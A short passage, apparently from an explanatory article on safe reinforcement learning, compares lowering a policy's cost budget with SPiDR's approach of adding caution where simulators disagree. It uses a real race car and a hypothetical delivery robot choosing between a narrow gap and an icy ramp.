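On the real race car, As and colleagues also tried lower budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the car's cost, but neither brought it within the original budget. They attribute this partly to the training algorithm, which failed to find a policy that met a budget of zero. A better algorithm might have made the comparison closer.

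They also argue that a lower budget makes a policy equally cautious everywhere, while SPiDR adds caution where the simulators' predictions differ. For example, a stricter risk limit made the delivery robot avoid the narrow gap and take the ramp, which turned out to be icy. If the designer had kept the original limit and included icy ramps in the uncertainty set, the robot would have used the gap, which was still as safe as before.
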